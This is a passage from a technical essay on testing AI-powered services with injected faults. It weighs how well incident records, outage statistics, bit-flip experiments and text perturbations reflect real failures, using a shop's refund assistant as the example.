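| Fault | Routing logic that confuses two groups of servers | A wrong configuration on TPU servers | A compiler bug |
| Error | A short request is on a long-context server | A rare token has a high probability | The best token is missing from the candidates |
| Failure | A worse answer | Foreign characters or broken code | A poorly chosen token |
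| Persistence | Permanent until the fix, with effects clustered by user | Permanent until the rollback, with occasional effects | Permanent in the compiler, with intermittent effects |
| How engineers found it | Users' complaints led to an investigation | The same investigation | They saw it first on Haiku 3.5; complaints then pointed to Opus 3 |

All three failures were silent, so the harness had no reason to try again, although a retry might have produced a better answer.

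The compiler bug was also very hard to reproduce. It occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behavior depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same code returned correct results on CPUs. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5. It also suspected that the bug affected Sonnet 4 and rolled back the change there, although a long investigation had failed to reproduce the bug on that model.

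### Why the evaluations missed the bugs

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and releases them to a small group first. It admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Suppose a hypothetical healthy model answers 80% of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly, and half of those correct answers would become wrong if their requests were misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the expected score drops by 0.8% × 80% × 1/2 = 0.32 percentage points. The standard error of a single run is about 1.3 points, so the drop is too small to detect reliably. For the drop to be twice the standard error of the difference between two independent runs, each run would need about 125,000 questions.

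For the worst hour, when 16% of requests were affected, the same calculation gives a drop of 6.4 points, which an evaluation of 1,000 questions would probably detect. But the evaluation would have to run during that hour and send its requests through the same router as customers' requests. An evaluation that sent its requests directly to a healthy server would find nothing wrong. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

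A second reason, according to Anthropic, is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A benchmark that grades only the final answer gives full marks to a reply that contains one stray Thai word and then continues correctly, even though a customer would see the word. In other cases the recovery keeps the error from taking effect, as when the model writes the wrong refund amount and corrects it before the harness sends the tool call.

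The engineers also often could not look at the failing requests, because Anthropic's privacy rules limit when they may read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. Users reported different symptoms on different models and platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load balancing change.

A similar problem occurred in the spring of 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, users again noticed worse answers, and neither the company's evaluations nor its own use of the product reproduced the problem at first. This time the causes were three changes to the code and settings around the model, and the serving software was unaffected. One change was an instruction to keep replies short, which had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later ran a broader set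 of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. Recording both episodes as "lower answer quality" would put them in the same category, although a tester would have to inject the faults at different boundaries.

### What Microsoft's incident records count

A postmortem explains how one fault led to a failure, but testers need records of many incidents to learn how common such faults are. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024, in services including Azure OpenAI, through which customers use OpenAI's GPT models. They used a broad dataset of hundreds of thousands of incidents to study how people detected and handled them, and a much smaller set of high-severity incidents, each with a detailed analysis of its cause, to study symptoms and causes. They classified each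 incident in the smaller set by its main symptom.

Degraded performance was the main symptom in 49.8% of these incidents. Either a single interface slowed down, or several failed together. Deployment failures made up 35.7%, such as when customers' fine-tuned models did not come online in a region. The remaining 14.5% were invalid inference, in which the service returned a bad result without an error. Most of these were low-quality answers (10.7% of all incidents). In the rest (3.8%), content filters let harmful text through or blocked harmless prompts.

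The online shop would get a misleading faultload if it copied these shares directly. It calls a model that is already deployed, so most deployment failures would not reach it. Of the remaining incidents, 77% are degraded performance and 23% are invalid inference. Even these figures are only a rough guide, because a provider that fails to deploy enough servers may also answer the shop's requests slowly.

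The causes were spread more evenly than the symptoms. Infrastructure accounted for 27.2%, configuration for 24.5%, code bugs for 21.5%, misuse by customers for 14.1% and operator mistakes for 12.7%. One symptom could have several causes. Gibberish, for example, can come from a faulty graphics processor or a software bug. When Chen and colleagues collected these figures, 45.9% of the services were still in development or preview, so the shares describe an early period and are not an estimate of what a customer would meet today.

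*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) gives more recent counts from another Microsoft dataset. It covers all 156 incidents of severity 2 or 2.5 that occurred between April and June 2025 on a platform for running models, and sorts them into four classes.

| Class | Incidents | Share | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 94 | 60% | Timeouts, exhausted resources, crashes |
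| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | Wrong deployment templates, bad machines |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Missing or wrong headers, invalid outputs |
| Operations | 6 | 4% | Rollout problems, faulty alerts |

The inference engine is the program that loads the model's weights and processes requests. Timeouts made up about 40% of its incidents and exhausted resources about 29%. These are closer to symptoms than to causes, so the classes overlap. If an incident had several contributing factors, the researchers used the one listed first in the incident summary. *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, a follow-up by Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues, gives an example. When the engine runs out of resources, the incident counts as infrastructure if a faulty machine was the cause, and as an engine failure if the machines were healthy but overloaded. When the researchers relabelled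 31 incidents, about 90% of the labels matched. That shows they applied the rule consistently, but the result still depends partly on how an engineer wrote the summary.

The study is more useful for judging how long faults persist. In 75 of the 156 incidents (48%), engineers took no action beyond monitoring, often because the problem was transient or the service recovered without help. Another 44 required an urgent change to code or configuration. The median time from start to mitigation was six to eight hours, depending on the month, and in May a quarter of incidents took about 49 hours or longer. A harness that retries for only thirty seconds would fail during many of these incidents.

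One case includes the number of requests as well as the number of errors, which is rare in these records. In February 2025, 2.72% of one customer's requests ended in a timeout message. Some long requests were still running when the front end timed out, and the model finished its answer after the customer had received the error. The platform's engineers then changed how it keeps connections open during long requests, and the rate fell to 0.47% in March and 0.01% in May. Ranganathan and colleagues report similar improvements for other customers but show figures for only one. A tester who uses last quarter's rate for this kind of fault could therefore be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred.

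### What severity filters and monitors leave out

The failures in the 156 incidents look quite different from Claude's in August 2025. Ranganathan and colleagues count the incidents by HTTP error code, the number a web service returns when a request fails, and the counts add up to 156. Code 500, a general server error, accounts for 115 of them. Even the incidents involving invalid output, of which there are about five, have an error code. In one case study, a speech model passed malformed output to the next program, which could not parse it and reported a server error. If that program had accepted the output, the incident might not have been recorded.

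Engineers can record only the failures that somebody notices, and automated monitors detect some kinds much more easily than others. Chen and colleagues show a monitor that raises an incident when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour. It would have missed Anthropic's routing bug whether the bug misrouted 0.8% of calls or 16%, because a misrouted call still counts as successful. Lowering the threshold would not help detect silent failures and would produce more false alarms. False alarms already made up 11.0% of the incidents that monitors reported for Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 3.8% for its other services.

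In the broad dataset, people reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other services. The researchers point to the number of services still in preview, monitors adapted from other kinds of software, and users' frequent reports of invalid inference. Every 100 monitor-reported incidents came from only about 26 different monitors, compared with 74 in other services. A few monitors therefore produced most of the records, and the shares in those records partly reflect which monitors existed.

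In the later dataset of 156 incidents, automated systems detected 115 (74%) before customers reported them. The dataset contains only high-severity incidents, all with error codes. Monitors are good at finding those, so the 74% doesn't show that monitoring had improved since the earlier study.

Severity filters also remove silent failures. Microsoft's scale runs from 0, the most critical, to 4, and Ranganathan and colleagues left out incidents less severe than 2.5 to avoid diluting the analysis. They acknowledge that this may underrepresent less severe problems. A total outage gets a high rating within minutes because it affects every customer at once, but a bug that makes 0.8% of answers somewhat worse for three weeks may never get one, even if it eventually leads to more wrong refunds.

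The two effects multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a service has 100 faults a year that cause errors and 100 that silently worsen answers. Engineers learn of all the faults that cause errors but only 30 of the silent ones, and they rate half of the recorded errors and a tenth of the recorded quality problems as severe. Records limited to severe incidents then contain 50 incidents with errors and 3 with bad answers, so silent faults make up about 6% of those records even though they are half of all faults.

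Chen and colleagues also required a detailed analysis of an incident's cause before they classified its symptom. This requirement is reasonable for a study of causes, but it favours faults that engineers can reproduce and explain. Anthropic's suspected compiler bug on Sonnet 4 would have been hard to include because the engineers never confirmed it.

### Public outage records

Customers do not see internal records, but they can read status pages. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected everything OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had published on theirs through August 2024. They found that ChatGPT's failures took longer to resolve than Claude's but occurred less often, and that failures at both companies followed weekly and monthly patterns. Testers therefore have reason to inject faults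 in bursts at busy times instead of spreading them evenly.

In one of their examples of a detailed record, user complaints about ChatGPT rose at around 17:30 on 10 April 2024. OpenAI's engineers began investigating at 17:56 and spent almost all of the next three hours finding the cause, which they identified at 20:39. They applied a fix ten minutes later and declared the incident resolved at 20:56.

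Providers summarise such incidents as availability. OpenAI counts a minute of partial outage, which affects a relatively small fraction of users, as 0.3 minutes of major outage. With *M* minutes of major outage and *P* minutes of partial outage in a day, which has 1,440 minutes,

availability = 1 − (*M* + 0.3*P*) / 1,440.

A partial outage of two hours therefore counts as 36 minutes and gives an availability of 97.5% for the day. A customer in the affected group had no service for the full two hours, an availability of 91.7%. Bad answers add no outage minutes. OpenAI's status page for *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) also states that its figures combine all models, subscription tiers and error types, so the shop's own experience could be better or worse.

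Even so, published availability is high. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, quotes the providers' own figures for one 90-day period as 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website, or about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. A shop can use such figures to estimate how often the model will be unreachable, but not how often its answers will be wrong.

Status pages rarely give a cause. Of the 542 incident reports that Chu and colleagues collected, only 33 included a postmortem. A typical entry, Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), mentions elevated errors, an identified cause and a deployed fix, but does not describe the cause. Incident reports for ordinary cloud services have the same problem. Chu, Ilager and colleagues gathered 3,087 reports from Amazon, Microsoft and Google for *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident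 Reports* (2026), but could extract root causes only from Microsoft's 127.

The public record of Claude's bad answers is more informative than most, but incomplete. In an update of 9 September 2025, Anthropic's status entry *Model output quality* (2025) listed two bugs, the misrouting and one that affected Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second bug. The bug that inserted Thai characters appears only in the postmortem that the entry links to. A researcher who counted status entries would count the three faults as one incident, with a title that describes a symptom.

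Public complaints are another source. *Downdetector* collects reports from users having trouble with a website, and its owner, Ookla, analysed those about four AI applications. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that the number of days on which a service received more than ten times its median number of complaints rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. User growth may explain part of the increase. The measure also detects sudden outages much better than gradual declines, because complaints about slightly worse answers arrive over weeks.

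A provider can find an outage quickly. Lucidworks sells search software and hosts language models for its customers. According to its postmortem (Lucidworks, 2026), a routine upgrade to Kubernetes, the software that manages its servers, made its models in one region unavailable at 16:18 on 28 May 2026. Customers received error codes 500 and 429, engineers declared an emergency 36 minutes later, and the models were back at 17:53. By contrast, Anthropic's routing bug, which degraded Claude's answers, lasted from 5 August 2025 until the first fix on 4 September.

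### The six checks for serving faults

Testers can already reproduce most of the faults in the incident records by putting a proxy, a program that relays messages, between the harness and the model service. The proxy can return error codes, delay replies or cut connections, much as Iannillo and colleagues do at the tool interface. The other two kinds of serving fault are harder to imitate.

| Check | Errors and timeouts | Wrong token selection | Misrouted requests |
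|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Common in every record | Two bugs at Anthropic | One bug at Anthropic |
| Frequency | The shop can count them in its logs | Anthropic gives no share of requests | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Location | A proxy in front of the service | Inside the serving software | A proxy that switches between models |
| Persistence | From seconds to days | Irregular, partly dependent on batch size | Often the same user's follow-up requests |
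| Effect | The same message reaches the harness | Similar, if the model continues from the wrong token | Unknown |
| Fidelity | Count the errors returned | Record every changed token | Record every switched conversation |

For errors and timeouts, the most likely mistake is in the persistence check. The Lucidworks outage lasted 95 minutes, or 0.22% of a thirty-day month. If a tester makes the proxy reject 0.22% of requests at random and the harness tries each request three times, only about one request in 94 million will fail all three attempts. During a real 95-minute outage, every attempt fails, so with steady traffic about one request in 455 would be lost over the month. The two faultloads have the same type and frequency of fault, but only the continuous outage shows that the harness needs a second provider or a queue for waiting requests.

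To inject wrong token selection, a tester needs access to the serving software. An injector that imitates programming mistakes, such as G-SWFIT, is poorly suited to reproducing the compiler bug, because the defect was in the compiler and became active only under particular conditions on particular chips. The tester can instead inject the error that the bug produced. On a server running an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), a few lines of code can remove the most probable token before the software selects one.

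Such an injection can do a lot of damage in a tool call. After the refund assistant writes "order 441", the model assigns nearly all the probability to "7" as the next token. If that token disappears, the software must choose another, and the harness may look up a different customer's order. Nothing signals the failure, because the request is well-formed.

The tester also has to choose an error rate, and a rate per token is very different from a rate per reply. Removing the best token in 1% of steps would affect about 87% of 200-token replies. To affect only 1% of those replies, the rate would have to be about 1 in 20,000 tokens. Both figures assume that errors occur independently, but a bug that depends on batch size might affect many tokens in one reply and none in the next. Anthropic has not published data that would show whether the errors clustered in this way. If the tester tries to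 reproduce the compiler bug itself, recording the experiment may also change the result, because debugging tools changed that bug's behaviour.

A company that rents access to a model cannot change the model's token probabilities. The company's proxy could insert a Thai word into a finished reply to test whether the harness notices. But in the real failure, the model kept writing after the wrong word, and it might have recovered or made further errors. Editing a finished reply doesn't reproduce that reaction, so this test fails the effect check for anything beyond the single word.

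The proxy can roughly imitate misrouting by sending 0.8% of conversations to another model and keeping them there until they end. Choosing that model is difficult because Anthropic has not published a comparison of the answers from the right and wrong servers. A smaller model might make mistakes that the misconfigured servers never made. The shop can still use the substitution as a stress test, for example to check whether the harness stops a wrong refund when the model's answers get worse halfway through a day. To estimate how many wrong refunds the real bug would have caused, the shop would need answers to the same prompts from both kinds of server, which only Anthropic could have collected.

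## Bit flips and corrupted weights

The chips that run a model can produce wrong numbers. A voltage dip, an ageing transistor or a high-energy particle can flip a bit in the memory that holds the weights or in the circuits that multiply them. Hardware engineers call a one-off flip a soft error. If nothing reports the wrong value, they call the result silent data corruption.

Most researchers who test language models against hardware faults inject bit flips. A short program can change any bit of any weight, and a single flip can ruin a model's output. It is harder to establish whether these flips resemble the faults that occur in data centres.

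### One flipped bit in a weight of 0.5

Many models use bfloat16, a format with 16 bits per number: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the mantissa. Apart from a few special cases, the value is

± (1 + *m*/128) × 2^(*e* − 127),

where *m* is the number in the mantissa bits and *e* the number in the exponent bits. For 0.5, *m* is 0 and *e* is 126, or 01111110 in binary.

| Flipped bit | Change | New value |
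|---|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | *m* = 1 | about 0.504 |
| Highest mantissa bit | *m* = 64 | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | *e* = 127 | 1 |
| Second-lowest exponent bit | *e* = 124 | 0.125 |
| Highest exponent bit | *e* = 254 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Sign bit | + becomes − | −0.5 |

The remaining exponent bits are all 1, so flipping any of them shrinks the weight. Of the 16 possible flips, one makes the weight enormous, and none of the others changes it by more than 1. The same is roughly true of any weight between −2 and 2, because its highest exponent bit is 0.

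The damage from a bit flip depends on the number format. Float16 has only five exponent bits, so the worst flip turns 0.5 into 32,768. With 8-bit integers in steps of 0.01, 0.5 is stored as the integer 50, and no single flip can change the weight by more than 1.28. As this arithmetic would suggest, *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) found that models recovered best from flips in integers, followed by float16, 32-bit floats and bfloat16. A 32-bit float has eight exponent bits, the same as bfloat16, but a random flip has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting the highest one, compared with 1 in 16 for bfloat16.

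### From the weight to the reply

A layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the products. Suppose the damaged weight has an input of 0.02 and the correct sum is 1.5. If the weight's lowest mantissa bit flips, the sum changes by about 0.00008. Bfloat16 numbers near 1.5 are about 0.008 apart, so rounding almost always removes the error.

A large error often reaches a normalisation step, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, commonly by dividing each number by the list's root mean square. Suppose the layer outputs (1, −2, 0.5, 1.5), and the worst float16 flip changes the last number to about 657.

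| | Before normalisation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1, −2, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.73, −1.46, 0.37, 1.10 |
| With the error | 1, −2, 0.5, 657 | 0.003, −0.006, 0.002, 2.000 |

Normalisation shrinks the error from 657 to 2, but it also shrinks the three correct numbers to almost zero. With the worst bfloat16 flip, the squares become too large for a 32-bit number, so the software treats the root mean square as infinite, and dividing by it turns every number in the list into zero.

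In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observed this spreading effect in two models. The most sensitive parts were the matrices whose results feed a normalisation step. Elsewhere, the software rounded results back to 8-bit integers, so no error could exceed the largest 8-bit value. The step that converts attention scores into numbers between 0 and 1 also limited errors.

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, found normalisation to be the least vulnerable part of a model, because generally fewer than 2% of the errors that appeared in its output changed the reply. This is compatible with Xie and colleagues' result, although the two seem opposed. Chai and colleagues studied random flips that first showed up in the normalisation step, and most random flips are small, while Xie and colleagues sent large errors into it. A tester who reads only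 one of these papers could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which part to protect.

An error in the model's final token scores matters only if it changes which token the software selects. If the model is choosing a refund amount and "45" scores much higher than "60", a small error in either score won't change the refund. Chai and colleagues found that the final layer, which computes these scores, was the most vulnerable layer in every model they tested. No later layer can absorb its errors.

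### Four ways to imitate a hardware fault

Testers can inject hardware faults at several levels, and each level leaves something out.

| What the tester changes | What it imitates | How long it lasts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bit in a stored weight | A memory fault | Until the software reloads the weight | Crashes caused by wrong memory addresses |
| A bit in the result of a calculation | A fault in the arithmetic circuits | One calculation | The same crashes |
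| A bit in a register, a small storage slot that GPU instructions use | A fault in the circuits that run the program | One instruction | Faults in parts that the instructions don't use, such as power management |
| A block of numbers, set to zero | A chip that discards failed calculations | One calculation | Very large wrong values |

Chai and colleagues injected faults at the level of GPU instructions. Some registers hold numbers from the model, while others hold memory addresses, and a bit flip in an address can make the program read from a location that doesn't exist. Simulating the chip's internal circuits would be more accurate but far slower, and summarising one text already took trillions of instructions.

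They tested six models with between 124 million and 3.2 billion weights, ran each one 4,000 times, and injected one to eight bit flips per run. Each run ended in an unchanged reply, a crash, or a silent corruption, which they defined as any change in the reply's tokens. On average, 21.7% of runs with one flip ended in a crash or silent corruption, compared with 85.6% of runs with eight.

The second figure adds little to the first. If each flip independently has a 21.7% chance of causing trouble, the chance that at least one of eight does so is 1 − 0.783⁸, or about 86%. The averages are therefore no evidence that the flips made each other worse.

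Crashes accounted for most of the increase. In the refund assistant's harness, a crash would appear as an error message or a timeout, and a proxy can already imitate both. Only silent corruption needs a special injector, and its frequency depended heavily on which bit flipped. Flips in the low bits corrupted fewer than 1% of replies without a crash. Flips in the highest exponent bit caused silent corruption in 23.4% of runs with GPT-2 models and 24.2% with Llama models. In one traced example, such a flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷.

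Counting any changed token as corruption is strict. "I have refunded €45" and "€45 has been refunded" would count as different, although both report the same refund. The comparison between tasks is also weak, because Chai and colleagues used only one question or text from each benchmark.

### When the flip happens

Huang and colleagues measured how many answers were correct instead of how many tokens changed. Their tool, LLMFI, injected one bit flip per answer into three models with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights, on thirteen benchmarks. A memory fault changed a weight for the rest of the answer, while a computation fault changed one intermediate result.

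They also varied the stage when the fault occurred. In the prefill stage, the model processes the prompt, stores intermediate results for later use, and produces the first token. In the decode stage, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

| Fault | BoolQ, computation | BoolQ, weight | HumanEval, computation | HumanEval, weight |
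|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.71 | 83.71 | 42.43 | 42.43 |
| During prefill | 82.81 | 82.05 | 40.18 | 38.23 |
| At the first token | 79.47 | 83.12 | 38.48 | 37.43 |
| During decoding | 83.71 | 83.71 | 41.99 | 41.85 |

In BoolQ, the first token is the answer, so a fault after that token cannot change the score. In HumanEval, weight faults did more harm than computation faults because a program needs many tokens and a damaged weight can affect all of them.

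The small losses during decoding are partly an artefact of how Huang and colleagues timed the faults. They chose the step for each fault at random from up to 512 tokens, but many answers were shorter, and a fault planned for token 400 never occurs in a 60-token program. Van der Kouwe and colleagues warned about this gap between planned and actual faultload, which here makes decoding look safer than it is.

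The refund assistant generates its tool call during decoding. In one mathematics problem, Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth token from token 4 to token 64. Faults at most positions had almost no effect, but those at two positions reduced accuracy by up to 10%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the reasoning depends on such tokens, as a calculation depends on its numbers. The "45" in a refund call is probably such a token, so a tester would learn more by injecting faults there than by spreading them over the whole reply.

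The studies differ on which layers are most vulnerable. Huang and colleagues found that computation faults did the most harm in the last three or four blocks of layers, where few later layers could correct them. Xie and colleagues found the earlier layers more vulnerable. Chai and colleagues found that the pattern depended on the model, and the first layer of the larger Llama model stood out. These experiments used different number formats, stages and measures, so a ranking of layers from one experiment isn't a reliable guide to which layers to protect against another kind of fault.

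### How many bits flip, and which ones

A tester can also give every bit the same small probability of flipping, called the bit error rate. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with rates from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴. They tested the damaged models on mathematics and programming problems and sorted the bad answers into four types: nonsense tokens, a switch of language, faulty reasoning, and stopping too early.

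Faulty reasoning was the most common type of bad answer at low fault rates, but nonsense became more common at high rates. In the programming tasks the change was abrupt, and every bad answer above a rate of 10⁻⁹ was nonsense.

A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, so at a rate of 10⁻⁹ about 112 of them flip. In bfloat16, about seven of those will be highest exponent bits. Flipping that bit makes a typical weight enormous, and seven such weights are probably enough to destroy the output. At 10⁻¹², the expected number of flips is only 0.11, so nearly 90% of trials would contain no flip. Much of the "faulty reasoning" at the lowest rates may therefore be the model's ordinary mistakes. Wrong tokens also don't prove that the hardware was at fault, because software can cause them too, as Anthropic's compiler bug did.

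*GoldenTransformer* (Howard, 2025) presents an open-source tool that makes fault-injection experiments easier to set up. It works with models from the public Hugging Face collection and can damage weights, intermediate results or the attention mechanism. The tester chooses the severity, such as the probability of a bit flip or the amount of noise. The tool can restore the original weights afterwards, and it saves the results so that others can repeat the experiment.

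Howard's own tests are small demonstrations. Adding random noise to the weights of any layer he tested reduced a classifier's accuracy on 50 film reviews. Single bit flips in GPT-2 had a statistically significant effect in only one of ten layers. However, the tool's bit-flip fault changes only mantissa bits, which can alter a weight by at most half its value. The test therefore excluded the flip that turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸, and it provides little evidence of how random flips across all bits would affect GPT-2.

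*Fault-tolerant foundation models* (McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, 2026) excludes enormous values for a different reason. Its experiments simulate a proposed low-voltage chip that saves energy but makes frequent errors. The chip would check its arithmetic and discard any group of four products that failed, which has the same effect as setting four numbers to zero. In the experiments, each group failed with a probability of up to 0.2.

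The experiments covered thousands of models with up to about 930 million weights. Models trained with these faults tolerated them well, and beyond a certain size, larger ones lost a smaller share of their capacity. Models trained without faults deteriorated quickly, and at high fault rates more training data could make them worse. These results are useful to designers of such chips, who might choose to accept losing up to a fifth of all products, but that figure is not an estimate of how often current GPUs fail.

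### Error-correcting memory

Data-centre GPUs normally repair a single flipped bit in a stored weight, which is the most convenient fault to inject. Their error-correcting memory stores check bits with the data. Suppose there are four data bits, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and three check bits, P, Q and R. P records whether the number of 1s among *a*, *b* and *d* is odd. Q does the same for *a*, *c* and *d*, and R for *b*, *c* and *d*. If *b* flips, P and R no longer match the data but Q still does. No other single flip causes this pattern, so the hardware can identify *b* and flip it back.

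With one more check bit for the whole group, the hardware can also detect that two bits have flipped, but not which two. It then reports an error and, on Nvidia's A100 and H100 GPUs, can also stop the programs that use the damaged memory. The refund assistant would get a failed request instead of a wrong amount.

Xie and colleagues exclude memory faults from ReaLM for this reason, and permanent faults because these are relatively easy to detect. Their experiments cover timing errors, which occur when a circuit doesn't finish a calculation before the next step begins. These errors become more common when operators lower the voltage to save energy. They tend to affect the higher bits, so the researchers flipped those bits in the 32-bit results of matrix multiplications.

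ReaLM catches these errors by comparing checksums of a multiplication's inputs and outputs, and it repeats the calculation only if the errors are large and frequent enough to matter. In one test at reduced voltage, errors raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with ReaLM. The extra circuits increased the chip area by 1.42%.

Huang and colleagues inject single flips into weights. They argue that not every GPU or on-chip circuit has full error correction, and that one flip is the smallest disturbance worth studying. Both points are reasonable, but the second is a reason to study how errors spread, not a claim about real faults. They also tried two flips in the same weight, to represent errors that memory cannot correct. Average accuracy fell from 63.97% with one flip to 61.92% with two. But standard error-correcting memory would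 report two flips so close together, so this fault would not normally be silent.

A wrong weight can still get past error correction. For example, a defective processor might corrupt the weight before it reaches the memory, and error correction would then preserve the wrong value. A tester could reproduce the effect of such a fault by flipping a stored bit, but would need other evidence of how often the fault occurs.

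### What hardware records show

Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, analysed 855 days of error logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs. The logs cover January 2022 to May 2024. The average time between errors was over 30 times longer for GPU memory than for the rest of the GPU hardware.

The logs don't show how often bits flipped in memory, because they omit single-bit errors, which the hardware corrects automatically. The GPU's recovery mechanisms limited the effect of double-bit errors on programs in 70.6% of cases. But recovery sometimes failed badly, and one memory error persisted for 17 days because nobody noticed that the GPU needed a reset.

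The weakest component was a small processor on the GPU that takes over management tasks from the main computer. Over 99% of its errors left the GPU unusable until it was restarted, and in one incident recovery took 23 hours. The average computer with GPUs was available 99.5% of the time, or down for about seven minutes per day.

A faultload based on these logs would consist mostly of crashes and long interruptions, with very few flipped weights. But like Microsoft's incident records, the logs miss silent failures.

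To count silent errors, engineers have to run calculations whose results they can check. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports such checks on chips already known to be defective. The median was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking for ordinary processors and 916,000 for machine-learning accelerators. The accelerator figure comes from thousands of training workloads and equals one wrong output per about 45 days of checking. The same chips kept making errors, at a much higher rate than radiation would be expected to cause.

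*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) attributes two further figures to Meta: silent corruption affects about 1 machine in 1,000, and a large training run can expect such an event every one to two weeks. These figures are second-hand, but a rough calculation for a run on 16,384 accelerators supports them. If 1 accelerator in 1,000 is defective and makes an error every 1,092 hours, the run has an error about every three days. If instead 1 machine in 1,000 has a single defective accelerator among its eight, the interval is about 22 days. The reported interval of one to two weeks falls between these estimates.

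Real faults of this kind persist, whereas most injection studies put a new, random fault into each run. The difference affects which defences seem to work. Huang and colleagues propose generating the first token twice and comparing the results. In their tests, this caught 82.2% of the transient faults that had reduced accuracy. But a defective chip might make the same mistake both times, which the comparison would miss. Running the second attempt on another machine would be safer.

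A single flipped bit may also be the wrong pattern to inject. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes a simulation of faults in a GPU's logic gates that took more than three million hours of simulator time. Some faults turned results into zero, infinity or "not a number", a code for invalid results. Others flipped bits, but only a minority of those flipped just one, much as Lanzaro and colleagues found for software bugs. The simulation provides better patterns, but it doesn't measure how often gates fail in use.

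### From conditional to absolute rates

The 21.7% reported by Chai and colleagues is the probability of an abnormal run given that a bit has flipped. The researchers caused every flip themselves, so the figure doesn't measure how often bits flip. Estimating how often a system fails also requires the rate of faults, as in Arlat's formula.

In the Delta logs, an error in the links between GPUs occurred every 6.9 hours across the whole system, and 66% of these errors led to a failed job, so the links caused a failed job about every 10.5 hours. An error in communicating with a GPU's power management unit was more likely to end a job, with about an 80% chance, but we would also need the rate of these errors to tell which of the two faults ended more jobs.

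A rough estimate of how often silent corruption affects replies has to combine figures from different systems. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 accelerators, of which ten are defective, and each defective one produces a wrong output every 1,092 hours. Together, the ten produce about 80 wrong outputs a year. If 21.7% of these affect a reply, about 17 replies a year are affected. If each accelerator serves 1,000 replies an hour, the provider sends 87.6 billion replies a year, so silent corruption affects about one in 5 billion.

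This estimate could easily be off by a factor of a hundred, because the error rate comes from training and a defective chip may corrupt much more than one bit. Even a rate a hundred times higher would be far below the 0.8% of requests that Anthropic's routing bug misdirected at first. If every accelerator were defective, the estimated rate would be a thousand times higher, but the 21.7% would not change.

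The average rate also obscures the fact that all 17 disturbed replies come from the same ten accelerators, where the rate is about one in 5 million. A provider therefore has good reason to look for defective chips, and should test its checks with faults that recur in the same place. Computers on satellites, one of the settings that motivated Chai and colleagues, are exposed to much more radiation and would need their own estimate. Bit flips caused by an attacker are a different class of fault, because their frequency depends on the attacker's access and aims, not on the hardware's failure rate.

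The online shop can almost ignore silent corruption when it estimates how many refunds will go wrong. The shop could still change a digit in a refund call as a stress test. Most hardware faults it notices will look like any other outage at its provider.

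## Misspelled, reworded and noisy inputs

Customers misspell words, leave out details and dictate messages in noisy rooms. To imitate this, researchers alter, or "perturb", a model's input text and measure how much worse its answers get. Such tests are easy to run, but a misspelled word is less obviously a fault than a flipped bit is.

### When an input counts as a fault

Suppose a customer writes to the refund assistant, "the hedphones in order 4417 arived broken, I want my mony back". The shop built the assistant for ordinary customers, so correct service includes understanding this message. If the model misreads it, the fault is a weakness in the model. The typos only activate that weakness, much as a voucher activated the bug in the order database.

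Now suppose the customer types order 4471 instead of 4417 by mistake. The model interprets the message correctly, but no model could recover the right number from this text. The assistant relies on customers to give their own order number, so this input breaks the interface's contract and is an external fault. The fault causes harm only if the harness doesn't check whose order it is. Correct service would be to ask the customer to confirm the number rather than guess it.

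The contract can be stricter when a program supplies the input. If the shop's web form is supposed to send four digits and sends "44l7", with a letter in it, the form has failed even if the model guesses the right number. Dictation software has also failed if a customer clearly says "no replacement" and it writes "replacement".

The two kinds of input need different tests. A misspelled message should lead to the same refund as the clean one, but a message with the wrong order number should not. Most benchmarks cover only the first kind, and two of the typo generators described below never alter numbers, so that the reference answer stays valid. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it leaves out mistyped order numbers, which could cost the shop the most.

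### How researchers perturb text

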